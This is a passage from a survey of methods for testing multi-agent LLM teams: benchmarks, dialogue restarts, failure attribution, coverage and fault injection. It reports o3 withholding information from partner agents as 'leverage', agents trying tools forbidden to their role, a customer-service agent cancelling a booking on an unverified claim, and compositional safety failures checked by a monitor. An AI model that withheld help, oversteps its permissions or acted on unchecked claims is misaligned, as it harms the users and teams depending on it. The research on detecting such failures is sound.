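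The results probably also differ from HiddenBench's because Silo-Bench gives agents more information to combine. A few sentences about a bridge and a tunnel are easy to put together, but sorting numbers from 100 agents takes a lot of calculation. The amount of data in Silo-Bench grew with the team, and at larger sizes even a single agent with all of it struggled. On the simplest tasks, GPT-OSS-120B working alone succeeded 97% of the time with two agents' worth of data but only 20% with a hundred agents' worth. The largest tests therefore do not meet Sun and colleagues' first condition, that one agent can solve the problem.

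It is also uncertain exactly how much success rates in Silo-Bench fall when agents have to coordinate. One table reports an average success rate of 34% for pairs of GPT-OSS-120B agents, but the figures for pairs in a second table average 62%. In both tables, larger teams did much worse. In the second table, teams of 50 and 100 agents had a success rate of zero on tasks where every agent's data could affect the answer.

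A third possibility is that agents know what their partners need and withhold it. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested this in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* with a game in which agents lose nothing by sharing. Ten agents each hold some of 100 pieces of information and work on tasks that require four pieces each. A public directory lists who has what. Agents can request and send as much as they like, the sender keeps a copy, and every agent has instructions to maximise the group's total revenue. But each agent earns revenue only from its own tasks, so it gains nothing for itself by helping.

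A simple program that always asks for information, shares it and submits tasks completes about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. Teams of Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that, o3-mini 50% and o3 only 17%. To find out why, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. When a program answered every request, o3 reached 95%, so it could ask for information and submit tasks. When a program made the requests and o3 answered them, it reached only 15%.

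About 39% of o3's private notes contained explicit language about withholding information or using it as leverage, compared with none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no bargaining. With a small bonus for each piece of information shared, o3's output almost tripled, to about half the maximum.

The case for deliberate withholding is weaker for o3-mini. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* counts it among the models limited by cooperation, and the paper's plain-language summary describes many of the systems as refusing to help. Yet o3-mini answered 95% of requests in ordinary games. Its score fell from 50% to 17% when a program made the requests, although perfect requests should make the game easier for a cooperative agent. Perhaps o3-mini could not handle the large number of incoming requests. If so, the automated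 test measures how well agents handle many messages as well as whether they cooperate.

### Whether stronger models close the gap

On puzzles where agents can see what information they are missing, the best models do almost as well in pairs as alone. Pairs of GPT-5 scored 0.99 on the 6 by 6 mazes, and their few failures occurred because the grading program didn't recognise their notation. They lost very little even on 10 by 10 mazes. On the 32 tasks of Sun and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 0.99 alone and 0.93 in pairs, while the weakest models lost roughly half their solo score. On constraint tasks, pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and pairs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro even beat the single agent.

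Sun and colleagues also say that the tax always falls as capability rises. Their main chart sorts the models by the size of the tax rather than by capability, so it can't show this, and the maze results include clear exceptions. For instance, pairs of Grok 3 mini scored 0.90, while pairs of the larger Grok 3 scored only 0.41.

Other studies find no reliable relationship between models' individual ability and how well they perform together. On HiddenBench, neither a model's size nor its solo accuracy predicted how well its groups did, and versions of GPT-5 were not substantially better than GPT-4.1 mini. Yadav and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.16 between general capability and performance in their game. But that estimate comes from only eight models, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the true relationship could still be strong.

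One likely reason for the disagreement is that the tasks demand different things. A strong model given a map full of question marks can list what it needs and ask for it. In a hidden-profile task, it must first suspect that its partners know something it doesn't. On HiddenBench, GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning scored 75 percentage points lower in groups than alone. Telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information differed raised their accuracy from about 20% to 37%, so not knowing this was only part of the problem.

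Mythos 5 scored 85%, which suggests that stronger models can overcome this obstacle too, though it remained below its solo baseline. The improvement was abrupt, with every other Claude model in the test scoring 36% or less, so developers can't assume that a somewhat better model will improve the group by a similar amount.

### How far puzzles stand for real work

Davidson and colleagues suspect that the gap would be wider in real work than in mazes. Results from CooperBench are consistent with this. Pairs of GPT-5 agents reached the goal in 97% of the mazes but completed only 28% of CooperBench's programming tasks, compared with 48% for a single GPT-5 agent. The programming tasks were also harder for a single agent, so the percentages are not directly comparable, but GPT-5 clearly still had a gap on code even though it had closed the gap on mazes.

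One reason may be that everything an agent knows about a small maze fits in one message. A strong agent can send its whole map, which leaves its partner with an almost ordinary single-agent problem. A programmer can't usefully send a colleague every file, decision and half-finished idea, so the difficult part is choosing what the colleague needs to know. Forced disclosure has the same limit, since it works well when each agent holds only a few relevant facts.

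Mistakes can also be easier to avoid or correct in real work. A coding agent can run a test, look up a partner's file or undo a change, whereas a maze attempt ends as soon as an agent steps into a wall. In the later CooperBench experiments, pairs that could fetch each other's code came much closer to the solo baseline.

The puzzles also don't show how often such failures happen in practice, because researchers choose puzzles that require communication. To build HiddenBench, Li and colleagues generated 200 tasks and kept the 57 that GPT-4.1 usually solved with all the facts and usually failed with only one agent's share. Scores also depend heavily on which of the benchmark's tasks are used. Gemini 2.5 Flash groups scored 55% on all 65 tasks but 17% on the sample of 18.

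The behaviours that Sun and colleagues identified may carry over better than the scores. They suggest, for example, that a coding agent should ask what a partner's function returns instead of guessing from its name, and that a reviewer should work through a change instead of trusting a confident description. They haven't tested this on real projects. In the hotel example, a simple check would be to have the booking agent restate the date in words before reserving a room. It would write "4 March", and the research agent could correct it.

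## Experiments that restart a dialogue from a chosen turn

Comparing complete dialogues can show that a team does worse than a single agent, but not which message made the difference, because two runs of the same task may have little in common by the tenth turn. To isolate the effect of one message, a tester can save a dialogue just before it, change only that message and let the agents continue. Both versions then share the same prefix, which is the part of the dialogue before the change.

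### How a restart works

The method has four steps:

1. Run the agents and save the full state before each turn.
2. Restore the state at a chosen turn and let the agents finish the task many times with the original message.
3. Restore the same state, change one thing, and let them finish the same number of times.
4. Compare the two success rates.

The tester can change a message, the model behind an agent, or the whole partner. In a variant of the hotel example, suppose the research agent reports the conference date as "3 April", and 14 of 20 continuations end with the right booking. The tester then restores the dialogue and replaces the date with "03/04". Only 5 of 20 continuations now succeed, all of them runs where the booking agent happens to ask what the date means.

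The success rates are 70% and 25%, a difference of 45 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14 to 66. If the wording made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about 1% of the time.

Continuing the dialogue only once from each version would prove little. Even if the true success rates are 70% for "3 April" and 25% for "03/04", the first would succeed and the second would fail in only 0.70 × 0.75 ≈ 53% of pairs. If both messages had a 70% chance of success, the same pattern would still appear in 0.70 × 0.30 = 21% of pairs.

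It is also misleading to compare the edited version with the original run instead of with fresh unedited continuations, because a failed run may succeed on a second try anyway. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) restarted failed runs of agents that did office work for a simulated online shop. When the restart began at a random step and repeated the agent's own action, 27.7% of continuations succeeded, even though the study kept only failures that rarely recovered when restarted from the first action with lasting effects, such as a refund. The chance of recovery without an edit can differ from turn to turn, so the unchanged version has to restart at the same turn as the edited one.

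The result also applies to only one prefix. Twenty continuations show how that dialogue tends to end, but a general claim about date formats would need prefixes from many requests.

### What the tester has to save

The transcript alone is not enough to restart a dialogue. The saved state should include:

- each agent's context, meaning its instructions, the messages it has received and any private notes
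- the state of the tools, such as the reservations in a database
- the files, including unfinished edits
- whose turn it is, which messages are still unread and how many steps remain
- the position of any random number generator in the software.

The random number generator's current state is easy to miss when saving a run. The generator produces a long sequence of numbers from a starting value, called a seed. A half-finished run has already used part of that sequence, so restoring only the seed restarts the sequence from the beginning.

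Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, measured the effect of this mistake. They saved 24 states of a benchmark in which tools sometimes fail at random, and used a fixed script rather than a language model to finish each task. Copies restored from the same saved state always behaved identically to one another, so a check that compared only the copies would have found nothing wrong. But the copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. Saving the position in the random sequence as well removed every difference.

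The script retried failed calls, so the final result was the same in every case. A comparison of success rates can therefore still be valid when the restoration is imperfect, provided that both versions start from the same restored state. Explaining why the original run failed requires a closer restoration, because the restored dialogue has to behave like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend also continuing the dialogue without edits and reporting how closely it matches the original. They found no such measurement in the methods they reviewed.

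Another way to rebuild a state is prefix replay, which repeats the recorded actions from the beginning. Canale and Soulis did this in their simulated shop and checked that every tool returned exactly the same output as before. When a language model runs on a provider's servers, a tester may not be able to reproduce the continuation exactly, so the comparison has to rely on success rates.

The edited message must also fit the rest of the state. Suppose the booking agent has already reserved a room for 4 March. If the tester then changes "03/04" to "3 April" in the agent's history, the booking will contradict the edited date. The tester should restore a state from before the reservation.

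A tester can keep the words of a message and change only its apparent author. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment that presented a model's own wrong claims as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. This change made the model explicitly correct the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often. In a team of agents, whether a mistake gets corrected might therefore depend on which agent seems to have made it.

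### Branching to find more failures

Testers can also use restarts to search for failures. DIVERT, a method from April 2026 by Nakash and colleagues, does this for customer-service agents talking to a simulated user. It first runs each task several times from the beginning and saves the state before every user message. A language model then reads a finished dialogue and picks the user message that, if reworded without changing what the user wants, would probably change the agent's behaviour most.

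The model writes three alternative messages for that turn. A program represents the meaning of each message as a list of numbers and selects the alternative least similar to the original. The agent continues from the saved state with this new message, and the resulting dialogue can branch again.

In one example, a customer wanted to cancel a flight but had no proof of insurance, so the agent passed the case to a person. DIVERT replaced the customer's message with one that gave an insurance confirmation number. The agent then cancelled the reservation, although the airline's records showed no insurance.

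Nakash and colleagues compared variants of the method with the same budget of 12 runs per task. The figures are averages for airline, retail and telecom tasks:

| Method | Failed runs per 100,000 agent tokens | Tasks with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 12 full runs | 13.6 | 78 |
| 8 full runs and 4 restarts, with the simulated user continuing as usual | 15.1 | 75 |
| The same, with a new user message that challenges the agent | 15.8 | 80 |
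| The same, with the least similar of three new messages | 16.2 | 81 |

The complete method found 19% more failures per token than full runs. But more than half of this gain came from restarting alone, which exposed failures in fewer tasks. Restarted runs reuse the beginning of the dialogue, so they average about 3,270 new agent tokens instead of 4,070. If that beginning already contains a fatal mistake, every run restarted from it counts as another failure. The number of tasks with a failure is better evidence of new discoveries, and the complete method raised it only from 78 to 81.

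The advantage was larger with a smaller budget. Two full runs and four branches exposed failures in 43 airline tasks, while six full runs exposed failures in 40 and used slightly more tokens.

DIVERT looks for unusual replies, so its failure rate does not estimate how often the agent would fail in normal use. The simulated user may also cause some of the failures. A language model judged that 25% of the new airline messages did not pursue the task's purpose, although the figure for ordinary simulated messages was 28%.

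DIVERT currently changes only the user's messages. A tester could branch on another agent's message in the same way, for instance by having the research agent report a date in a different format. The replacement would have to be a message that agent might really send, or the test would find failures that never occur in the actual team.

### Swapping a model partway through

In the maze study, weak models seemed to do better when a strong partner opened the dialogue. Davidson and colleagues tested this with what they call relay inference. They froze the first 2, 4, 6 or 8 turns of existing dialogues and then replaced one of the models. They ran each combination of models and freezing point at least 100 times.

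In half the trials, the strong model o3 began the dialogue with a weak model, and a second copy of the weak model then replaced o3. In the other half, two copies of the weak model began, and o3 later replaced one of them. The weak model was either GPT-4.1 mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

A single message from o3 substantially improved the scores of both weak models. When the researchers froze two turns, o3 had written only the opening message and had seen only its own half of the map, so it could not have revealed the solution. Its message set the coordinate system and starting position, which made the weak models' task simpler.

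Bringing in o3 later was less effective, and its benefit shrank as the weak models' opening exchange grew longer. Davidson and colleagues suggest that o3 imitated the vague style of the conversation it joined. But a longer opening exchange also contains more moves, and stepping into a wall ends the attempt, so o3 may sometimes have taken over after the attempt had already failed. Restarting only from opening exchanges without a wrong move would help separate the two explanations.

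These results favour using a strong model at the start of a dialogue when a developer can use it for only a few messages. This may not hold for tasks where agents can undo their early mistakes.

### Judging an agent that intervenes in a group

Two versions of an agent are harder to compare when each speaks several times. Suppose both are designed to help a group reach a decision. Their first messages can respond to the same discussion, but each then takes the discussion in a different direction. By the fifth message, one version may be addressing a group that almost agrees while the other faces an open dispute. Ratings of those two messages would partly measure how difficult each situation was.

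*Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy, 2025) studies agents of this kind. The intervention agent looks for points on which participants hold contradictory beliefs and prompts them to slow down and reconsider, without supplying answers. The aim is to build common ground, the set of beliefs that the participants share.

One of their tasks is a classic card puzzle. Four cards show D, A, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. A group must choose the fewest cards to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel with an odd number would break the rule. In the other task, three participants use a balance scale to work out the weights of coloured blocks.

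Nath and colleagues generated training dialogues through role-play. One copy of GPT-4o acted as the intervention agent, and a second copy wrote all the participants' lines. At each of 15 turns, the intervention agent identified a disagreement and proposed several interventions. The second copy responded to each one and rated how much it helped from 1 to 10. The best intervention was added to the dialogue, and the best and worst together became a training example.

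Like a restart, this procedure compares candidates at a given turn that all responded to the same discussion. However, it follows each candidate for only one response, and the model that played the group also does the rating. An intervention that makes people doubt a popular answer might look unhelpful at first but lead them to the right solution several turns later.

The researchers evaluated the trained agents in complete role-played discussions, measuring whether the participants' beliefs converged and whether the final solution was correct. Both measures are necessary because a group can agree on the wrong answer. Whole discussions allow a fair overall comparison of two agents if both start with the same tasks and similar groups, but they don't show which intervention helped.

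A sensible intervention can fail because the group changes it. For example, the agent might suggest turning over an odd number without saying that the even number is irrelevant. The group might then choose A, 7 and 4, which is wrong because turning over 4 cannot reveal a violation. Nath and colleagues prove that some common training methods produce the best policy only if partners act on suggestions without modifying them. An agent trained to be robust to such changes helped groups reach correct solutions significantly more often than agents trained with common methods.

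One model wrote every participant's lines in the training dialogues, so no participant had context that the others lacked. The agent may therefore have had little practice with disagreements caused by hidden information, such as those in the hidden-profile tasks.

Canale and Soulis compared interventions made at different points in a run by giving each one its own control. Five supervisor models each watched the same 87 runs of an office agent and could replace one action per run. For each intervention, the researchers continued the run from that step five times with the supervisor's action and five times with the agent's original action. They scored the intervention by the difference between the two success rates.

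The results show that explaining a failure and preventing it can be different skills. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45 percentage points when it read 62 complete runs and knew that they had failed, but by only 31 points when it watched the same runs live. Most of its live interventions made the agent read a document or record, often well before the mistake, so the agent could still make the mistake afterward. Three other models showed no significant difference between the two conditions.

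### Finding the turn that decided a failure

Failure attribution is the task of finding the agent and turn that decided a failure. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) defines the deciding turn through an imagined restart. Keep everything before turn t, replace the action at t with the ideal one, and let the agents continue. If the run now succeeds, the turn was decisive. If several turns qualify, the earliest one is the answer:

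t* = min{t : correcting turn t changes the failure into a success}

Most early work estimated this turn by reading the transcript, without rerunning anything. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When dataset of labelled failures from 127 multi-agent systems. One of the dataset's two subsets has runs of at most ten turns, while runs in the other average 52, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026). Zhang, Yin and colleagues identified the labelled turn in about 26% of the short runs and 9% of the long ones.

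Later methods have scored higher. *AgenTracer*, a small model trained to trace failures, beat much larger general-purpose models on this dataset by up to 18%. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) describes a method that first works out which steps depend on which, then uses a language model to judge whether each suspected step introduced an error or passed on an earlier one.

A method can score well at locating failures without identifying what caused them. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that a rule that always selects the last step as the point of failure was right 67% to 96% of the time in their data. In most of these failures, the agent had stopped too early, and the label marked the step where it stopped. The researchers replayed 596 failures and found only 66 with a step that had made the goal unreachable.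 On those 66, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

The replay test is stricter than the definition above. An agent that stops too early may never make the goal unreachable, yet replacing its last action could still make the run succeed. Two benchmarks can therefore attribute the same failure to different turns because they use different criteria.

Restarts can also produce failures with a known cause. *Who&When Pro* replays the beginning of a successful run exactly and then injects an error, which yielded 12,326 labelled failures. The training data for *AgenTracer* also came from replay and injected faults.

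But injected errors can leave traces that have nothing to do with the failure. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined 311 *Who&When Pro* runs of an agent that plays text games. GPT-4.1 found the error in 59% of them. A simple word-based classifier found it in all of them, even though it processed each step separately and could not compare a claim with earlier events. In all but one run, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the injected error, so the last step with reasoning revealed where the error was.

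Models trained on these labels scored almost 100%. When Xu and Gao filled in plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while the scores of models without this training fell by at most 9.

### Checking a suspected turn by running it again

Some methods test their diagnosis of a failure by rerunning part of the dialogue. *DoVer* (2025) forms a hypothesis about what went wrong in a multi-agent run, edits the suspected message or plan, and resumes the run from a saved point. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the agent choose again at a suspected step and measures how the distribution of outcomes changes. Its published validation uses synthetic examples in which the cause is known.

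Canale and Soulis turned this idea into a benchmark that doesn't need a human to decide which turn caused the failure. A model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action. The original agent then continues the run from that action five times, and the model's score is the success rate of these continuations minus that of the paired control.

Grok 4.7, the best of 13 models, raised the success rate on 62 failures by 51 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 40 to 63). The differences between models were too small to rank them reliably, and all 13 failed on the same five cases. The runs came from single agents, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well models diagnose failures between agents.

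Agreeing with a label was again a different skill from repair. GPT-6 Astra would have ranked first if the benchmark had scored models on choosing the same step as most others, but it ranked eighth on its repairs.

One run shows how hard it can be to name a single decisive turn. The agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Different models proposed changes at three steps:

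| Step | Proposed change | Successes after the change | Successes with the original action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Look up a particular order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 42 | Refund a different amount | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 43 | Send a different email | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Changing step 43 helped most, but changing step 34, which came earlier, also seemed to help. The formal definition treats success after a correction as yes or no, whereas a real correction changes the probability of success. A tester has to decide how much that probability must rise before a turn counts as decisive, and five continuations give only a rough estimate of the increase.

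### Where restarts stop working

Checking every turn takes a lot of compute. For a 30-turn dialogue, running 20 continuations with the original message and 20 with an edited one at each turn makes 1,200 continuations. They average about half the length of the dialogue, so together they take roughly as much compute as 600 full runs. Testing only a few suspected turns takes much less, but it depends on suspecting the right ones.

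A restart also requires an environment that can return to an earlier state. A tester can reverse a refund in a simulated shop but can't unsend a real email, so the agents need test copies of every service they use. If one agent belongs to another company, the tester may not have access to its context or database. *DoVer* reports that adding save points to existing systems took considerable engineering work, even within one organisation. Systems whose agents act without waiting for each other would need further changes.

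Failures that rarely repeat are hard to diagnose by restarting the dialogue. Canale and Soulis collected 124 ordinary failures but kept only 62, because in the others the agent often succeeded when it tried again or restarted. With a stronger agent, 210 attempts produced only three failures that recurred in fresh attempts, and for each of the three, at least 60% of restarts succeeded without any correction. As agents improve, more of their failures may come from unlucky errors on choices they usually get right.

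Some failures have several necessary causes. In the original hotel example, the booking goes wrong because the research agent writes the day first and the booking agent reads the month first. Correcting either step would make the run succeed, so both are decisive. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a failure can have several decisive steps and that benchmarks pick the earliest. Under that rule, the research agent is blamed only because it acted first. This matters especially for emergent failures, where each agent may have followed its own instructions correctly.

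*Causal Agent Replay* divides the credit with Shapley values, a method from game theory. The method averages how much each correction adds across the possible orders of making the corrections. In the hotel example, whichever correction comes first fixes the run and the other adds nothing, so each step receives half the credit.

Failures with equal Shapley values can need different fixes. Suppose instead that one agent gives the wrong date and another books the wrong city. Correcting either mistake alone still leaves a useless booking, so no single turn is decisive. The Shapley values are again one half each, because the run succeeds only after the second correction, in whichever order the two are made. But the developer now has to fix both agents, whereas fixing either one was enough before.

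Restarting the dialogue with both turns corrected would reveal the difference, but only if the tester already suspects that pair. Testing every pair in a 30-turn dialogue would take 8,700 runs, with 20 continuations for each of the 435 pairs.

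## Tests that cover the links, combinations and partners in a system

Restarting a dialogue is most useful when a tester already suspects a particular turn. To look for unsuspected problems, the tester can list the system's parts and the connections between them, then check that the tests use each one at least once. This list stays the same however long the agents talk, while the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the length of the dialogue.

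### Counting the links

*Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) applies this idea to teams of agents. It represents a system as a graph whose nodes are agents and tools. The edges show which tools each agent may use, which it must not use, and which other agents it can hand the conversation to.

The main example is an airline's customer service system, taken from OpenAI's sample code. A triage agent receives every request and hands it either to an FAQ agent, which answers common questions, or to a seat agent, which changes seat assignments. Both can hand the conversation back. The FAQ agent has a tool for looking up answers and the seat agent has a tool for changing seats, and neither tool is open to any other agent. Four criteria specify what the tests must show:

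| Criterion | What at least one test must show | Number in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | The agent takes part in a conversation | 3 |
| Permitted tools | The agent calls a tool it may use | 2 |
| Forbidden tools | A request tempts the agent to use a forbidden tool, and the record shows what happened | 4 |
| Delegation | The agent hands the conversation to a particular other agent | 4 |

There are 13 obligations to test. Three are that each agent takes part. Six cover the pairs formed by the three agents and two tools, of which two are permitted and four forbidden. The last four cover the handoffs from the triage agent to each specialist and back. Ten conversations are enough to cover all 13, because any test of a tool or a handoff also shows that the agent takes part.

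A system with *a* agents and *t* tools has at most *a* + *at* + *a*(*a* − 1) obligations. For 12 agents and 12 tools, the maximum is 288.

An agent meets the criterion for forbidden tools only if it avoids calling them in tests that give it a reason to. If no test gives the FAQ agent a reason to change a seat, its record of never changing one isn't evidence that it would refuse.

A language model produces the tests by writing a customer message for each obligation, without naming the agent or tool. A program runs the system with this message and checks the record for the required event. If the event is missing, the model tries again with information about what happened, for up to five attempts in total.

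Kahani and Bagherzadeh tried this once on each of ten systems, which had 403 obligations in total. The messages triggered 45 of the 65 permitted tool uses and 31 of the 41 handoffs. Most misses involved agents that a request could reach only through several handoffs, or specialists with overlapping roles. The test program caused others. One system accounted for 11 of the 20 missed tool uses, and many of its "tools" were handoffs that the program could not call as tools.

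The model also led agents to try a forbidden tool in 23 of 248 cases. In a financial research system, some requests for a complete and verified answer led the planning agent to try to verify the answer itself instead of leaving that to the agent responsible. The customer might still have received a plausible answer, so a test that graded only the answer could have missed the problem.

However, Kahani and Bagherzadeh did not run such tests for comparison, so we don't know how many of the 23 violations those tests would have missed. The test program also supplied stand-ins for the forbidden tools so that it could record attempts to use them. These attempts show that an agent would overstep its role if it could, but the original product might have made the call impossible.

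### When a covered link still fails

A link counts as covered after it has worked once, so coverage can hide repeated failures. In another of the ten systems, a general assistant was supposed to transfer users who preferred Spanish to a Spanish-speaking agent. It answered the first three test messages itself, including one from a user who said they were more comfortable in Spanish. It made a transfer only after the fourth message, which suggested connecting the user with someone who could help in Spanish. The coverage report lists this handoff as exercised, but the three failed attempts are better evidence of what an ordinary Spanish speaker would experience.

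The hotel example has seven obligations if each of its two agents has one tool of its own and the only handoff is from research to booking. A single request about a conference on 25 April would cover five: both agents, both permitted tools and the handoff. The test would still miss the fault in the handoff, because the booking would be correct. Kohl and colleagues cite an old rule of software testing that tests can show that errors exist but not that none remain.

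A tester who suspects that dates matter can make the list more detailed, for example by requiring the handoff to work for both ambiguous and unambiguous dates.

Tests can also cover the orders in which agents speak. *FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes short videos. A script writer works first, then a voice actor and a graphic designer, and finally a director, who is meant to assemble the video and then end the conversation. Each agent could do its job, but the software did not let any agent speak twice in a row. After delivering the video, the director could not speak again to end the conversation, so the agents kept going in a loop.

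FLARE reads a system's source code and uses a language model to work out what each agent should do and which speaking orders are valid. It then runs the system repeatedly while varying the models, their temperature and, where the design allows, the starting order. It is more likely to reuse variations that lead to new behaviour. Two language models compare records of the runs with the expected behaviour, one looking for violations and the other checking the first model's findings.

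FLARE covered 97% of the valid speaking orders in 16 open-source applications and found 61 failures. Three older testing tools covered up to 87% of the orders but found only two to six crashes each, because they could not detect when a run finished normally but gave a bad result. High coverage therefore reveals few failures unless there is also a good way to judge whether each run was correct.

Of the 61 failures FLARE found, only 5 were crashes. Another 15 concerned the speaking order or the end of the conversation. The remaining 41 were failures in an agent's own task or its use of tools, such as analysing property in Milan instead of Rome. Good tests of single agents might have caught many of these 41. The count also depends on the model FLARE uses. It found 56 non-crash failures with GPT-4.1 and 67 with Gemini 3 Pro.

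### Testing every pair and every triple

Some faults appear only when several parts are present together. To find them, combination testing covers every part alone, then every pair, then every triple. For ten parts, this takes 175 tests (10 single parts, 45 pairs and 120 triples), compared with 1,023 for every possible group.

A tester can often cover many pairs at once. Ten settings that can each be on or off have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen tests are enough to try every pair of settings in all four ways: both on, both off, and each on without the other. If one of those tests fails, the tester still doesn't know which settings caused the failure. To show that a failure needs three parts, the tester also has to run all the smaller combinations of those parts.

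In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this for the updates a self-improving agent makes to its memory, instructions, skills and tools, rather than for agents in conversation. In their introductory example, one update adds Bob to a group of authorised users and another adds a bank account to those the group can access. Bob can access the account only if both updates are made.

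For each set of three updates, the researchers tested eight versions of the agent: one without the updates, three with a single update, three with a pair and one with all three. A set was eligible only if the first seven versions were safe and still did their task. They tested pairs of updates in the same way, with four versions for each pair.

| Benchmark | Pairs that failed although each update was safe | Triples that failed although every smaller combination was safe |
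|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 22 of 157 (14%) | 15 of 138 (11%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18%) | Too few eligible triples |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |

A developer who checked every update and every pair would have approved all 18 triples that failed. Spera's theorem about combined capabilities predicts this kind of case, although these agents were real and the updates came from ordinary self-improvement rather than an attacker.

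The percentages are less informative. All the AgentDojo triples came from 11 updates and 60 variants of one request to calculate a refund, so the 11% describes a single narrow situation. The paper also mentions no repeated runs. If an agent behaved unsafely at random in 11% of runs, whatever its updates, then 11% of the eligible triples would fail by chance. Zhang and colleagues looked in the records for evidence that the combination had caused each violation, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but running each version several times would test this more directly.

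The design carries over to dialogues better than the rates do. Suppose a developer wants to upgrade three agents in a team. The developer can run all eight combinations of old and new versions on the same tasks. If only the team with all three new versions fails, no test of a single upgrade or a pair of upgrades would have revealed the problem. Using an agent's old version instead of removing the agent also ensures that the others still have a partner.

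The number of mixtures doubles with each additional agent, so a large team needs a way to check only some of them. Zhang and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which updates are likely to interact and checks a combination only when the agent is about to act on it. The monitor reduced pair failures on AgentDojo from 22 to 2 while checking about a third of the agent's actions. Checking every action reduced them to 1 but added about three times as much time.

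### Planting a fault to see who notices

In fault injection, testers deliberately make one agent or message faulty to see whether the other agents notice. In Roitman's example, a stand-in that always cites an invented study replaces a worker agent, and the test passes if the critic agent rejects the citation. This critic has to do its own checking, unlike the mocked critic in the insulin example.

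*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) plants 15 types of fault by changing an agent's instructions, rewriting its output or sending messages to the wrong place. One type of rewriting turns "likely" into a definite statement, and another removes an important condition from a plan. Teams of agents that could go back and revise their work survived over 40% of the faults that made simple pipelines fail. Stronger models were not always more robust, partly because they followed corrupted instructions more faithfully.

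In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced faults into the messages of 15,882 runs. The runs covered 100 tasks, including online shopping, website administration and software repair. They dropped, delayed or altered a message, replaced it with an old one, or removed part of its content. They also ran every task without a fault for comparison.

The tests used three models and three arrangements of agents. In the first, a pipeline, a planner instructed a worker, the worker sent its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier passed it to an agent that made the final decision. The second was the same except that the worker also sent its evidence directly to the deciding agent. In the third, a supervisor gave the worker its task and checked the result.

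About 80% of the runs with a fault failed. Teams with the direct route still succeeded in 53% of runs, compared with 3% for each of the other arrangements. Task difficulty does not explain the low scores, because about 97% of runs in the pipeline and supervisor arrangements failed even when the same team had succeeded without the fault.

The direct route helped because it carried a second copy of the evidence. When the worker's message to the verifier was lost, teams with this route succeeded 66.5 percentage points more often than teams using the pipeline. When the fault came earlier, the difference was less than one point, because both routes lacked the same information. In a follow-up test, corrupting the evidence on every route made all 18 runs fail. Changing the model fixed at most 4.5% of failed runs, while adding the direct route fixed 19% to 27%.

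Agents noticed some faults much more easily than others. Of 8,335 failures with complete records, 21% gave no immediate warning. This share was 76% when part of a message was missing, but zero when the worker's final message didn't arrive at all. An incomplete message can look normal, but the next agent can't work if the message never arrives.

Zhou and colleagues also counted some runs with correct answers as failures. In one run, a verifier accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. The agents' final answer was right, but the run failed because the evidence for it had not arrived. This standard makes sense for work that someone must be able to check, but the failure rates would probably be lower if the study had scored only the answers.

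A team can also succeed without noticing a fault. In a smaller experiment, every team with the direct route completed its task despite the planted faults, but in 97% of these runs an agent accepted wrong evidence. A fault-injection test should therefore record whether an agent detected the fault as well as whether the team succeeded.

An earlier study seems to contradict these results on team arrangements. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent in a team produce errors. Performance fell by 5.5% in hierarchies, 10.5% in teams of equals and 23.7% in pipelines. In the later study by Zhou and colleagues, the hierarchy did as badly as the pipeline.

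The results probably differ because the top agent in Huang and colleagues' hierarchies could compare answers from several agents working on the same problem, while Zhou and colleagues' supervisor relied on one worker. Both results suggest that a team can recover from an error if it has another source for the affected information. Huang and colleagues used much older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so their exact figures may no longer apply.

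Planted errors sometimes improved results. They raised one score by 12% in a system where agents debate before a judge decides. Agents that never encounter mistakes may have little reason to question their partners.

Fault injection measures how a team responds to a fault but doesn't measure how often that fault occurs. It also covers only the faults on the tester's list. MAS-FIRE's fault types include invalid date formats, which cause an immediate error, whereas the "03/04" in the hotel example is a valid date.

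### Partners the agent has not met

An agent that never changes can still get new partners, for instance when another company upgrades its own agent. Many developers first test an agent with a copy of itself, which is convenient but covers few of the possible pairs. Ten different agents can form 100 pairs if it matters who speaks first, and only ten of these match an agent with its own copy.

An agent that works well with a copy of itself can still fail with other partners, because copies share habits. If one British team had built both agents in the hotel example, both would write the day first, and every booking would be right. If the research agent were then paired with an American partner, bookings for 132 dates of the year would go wrong. More tests with copies would not reveal this fault, because both agents would always read dates the same way.

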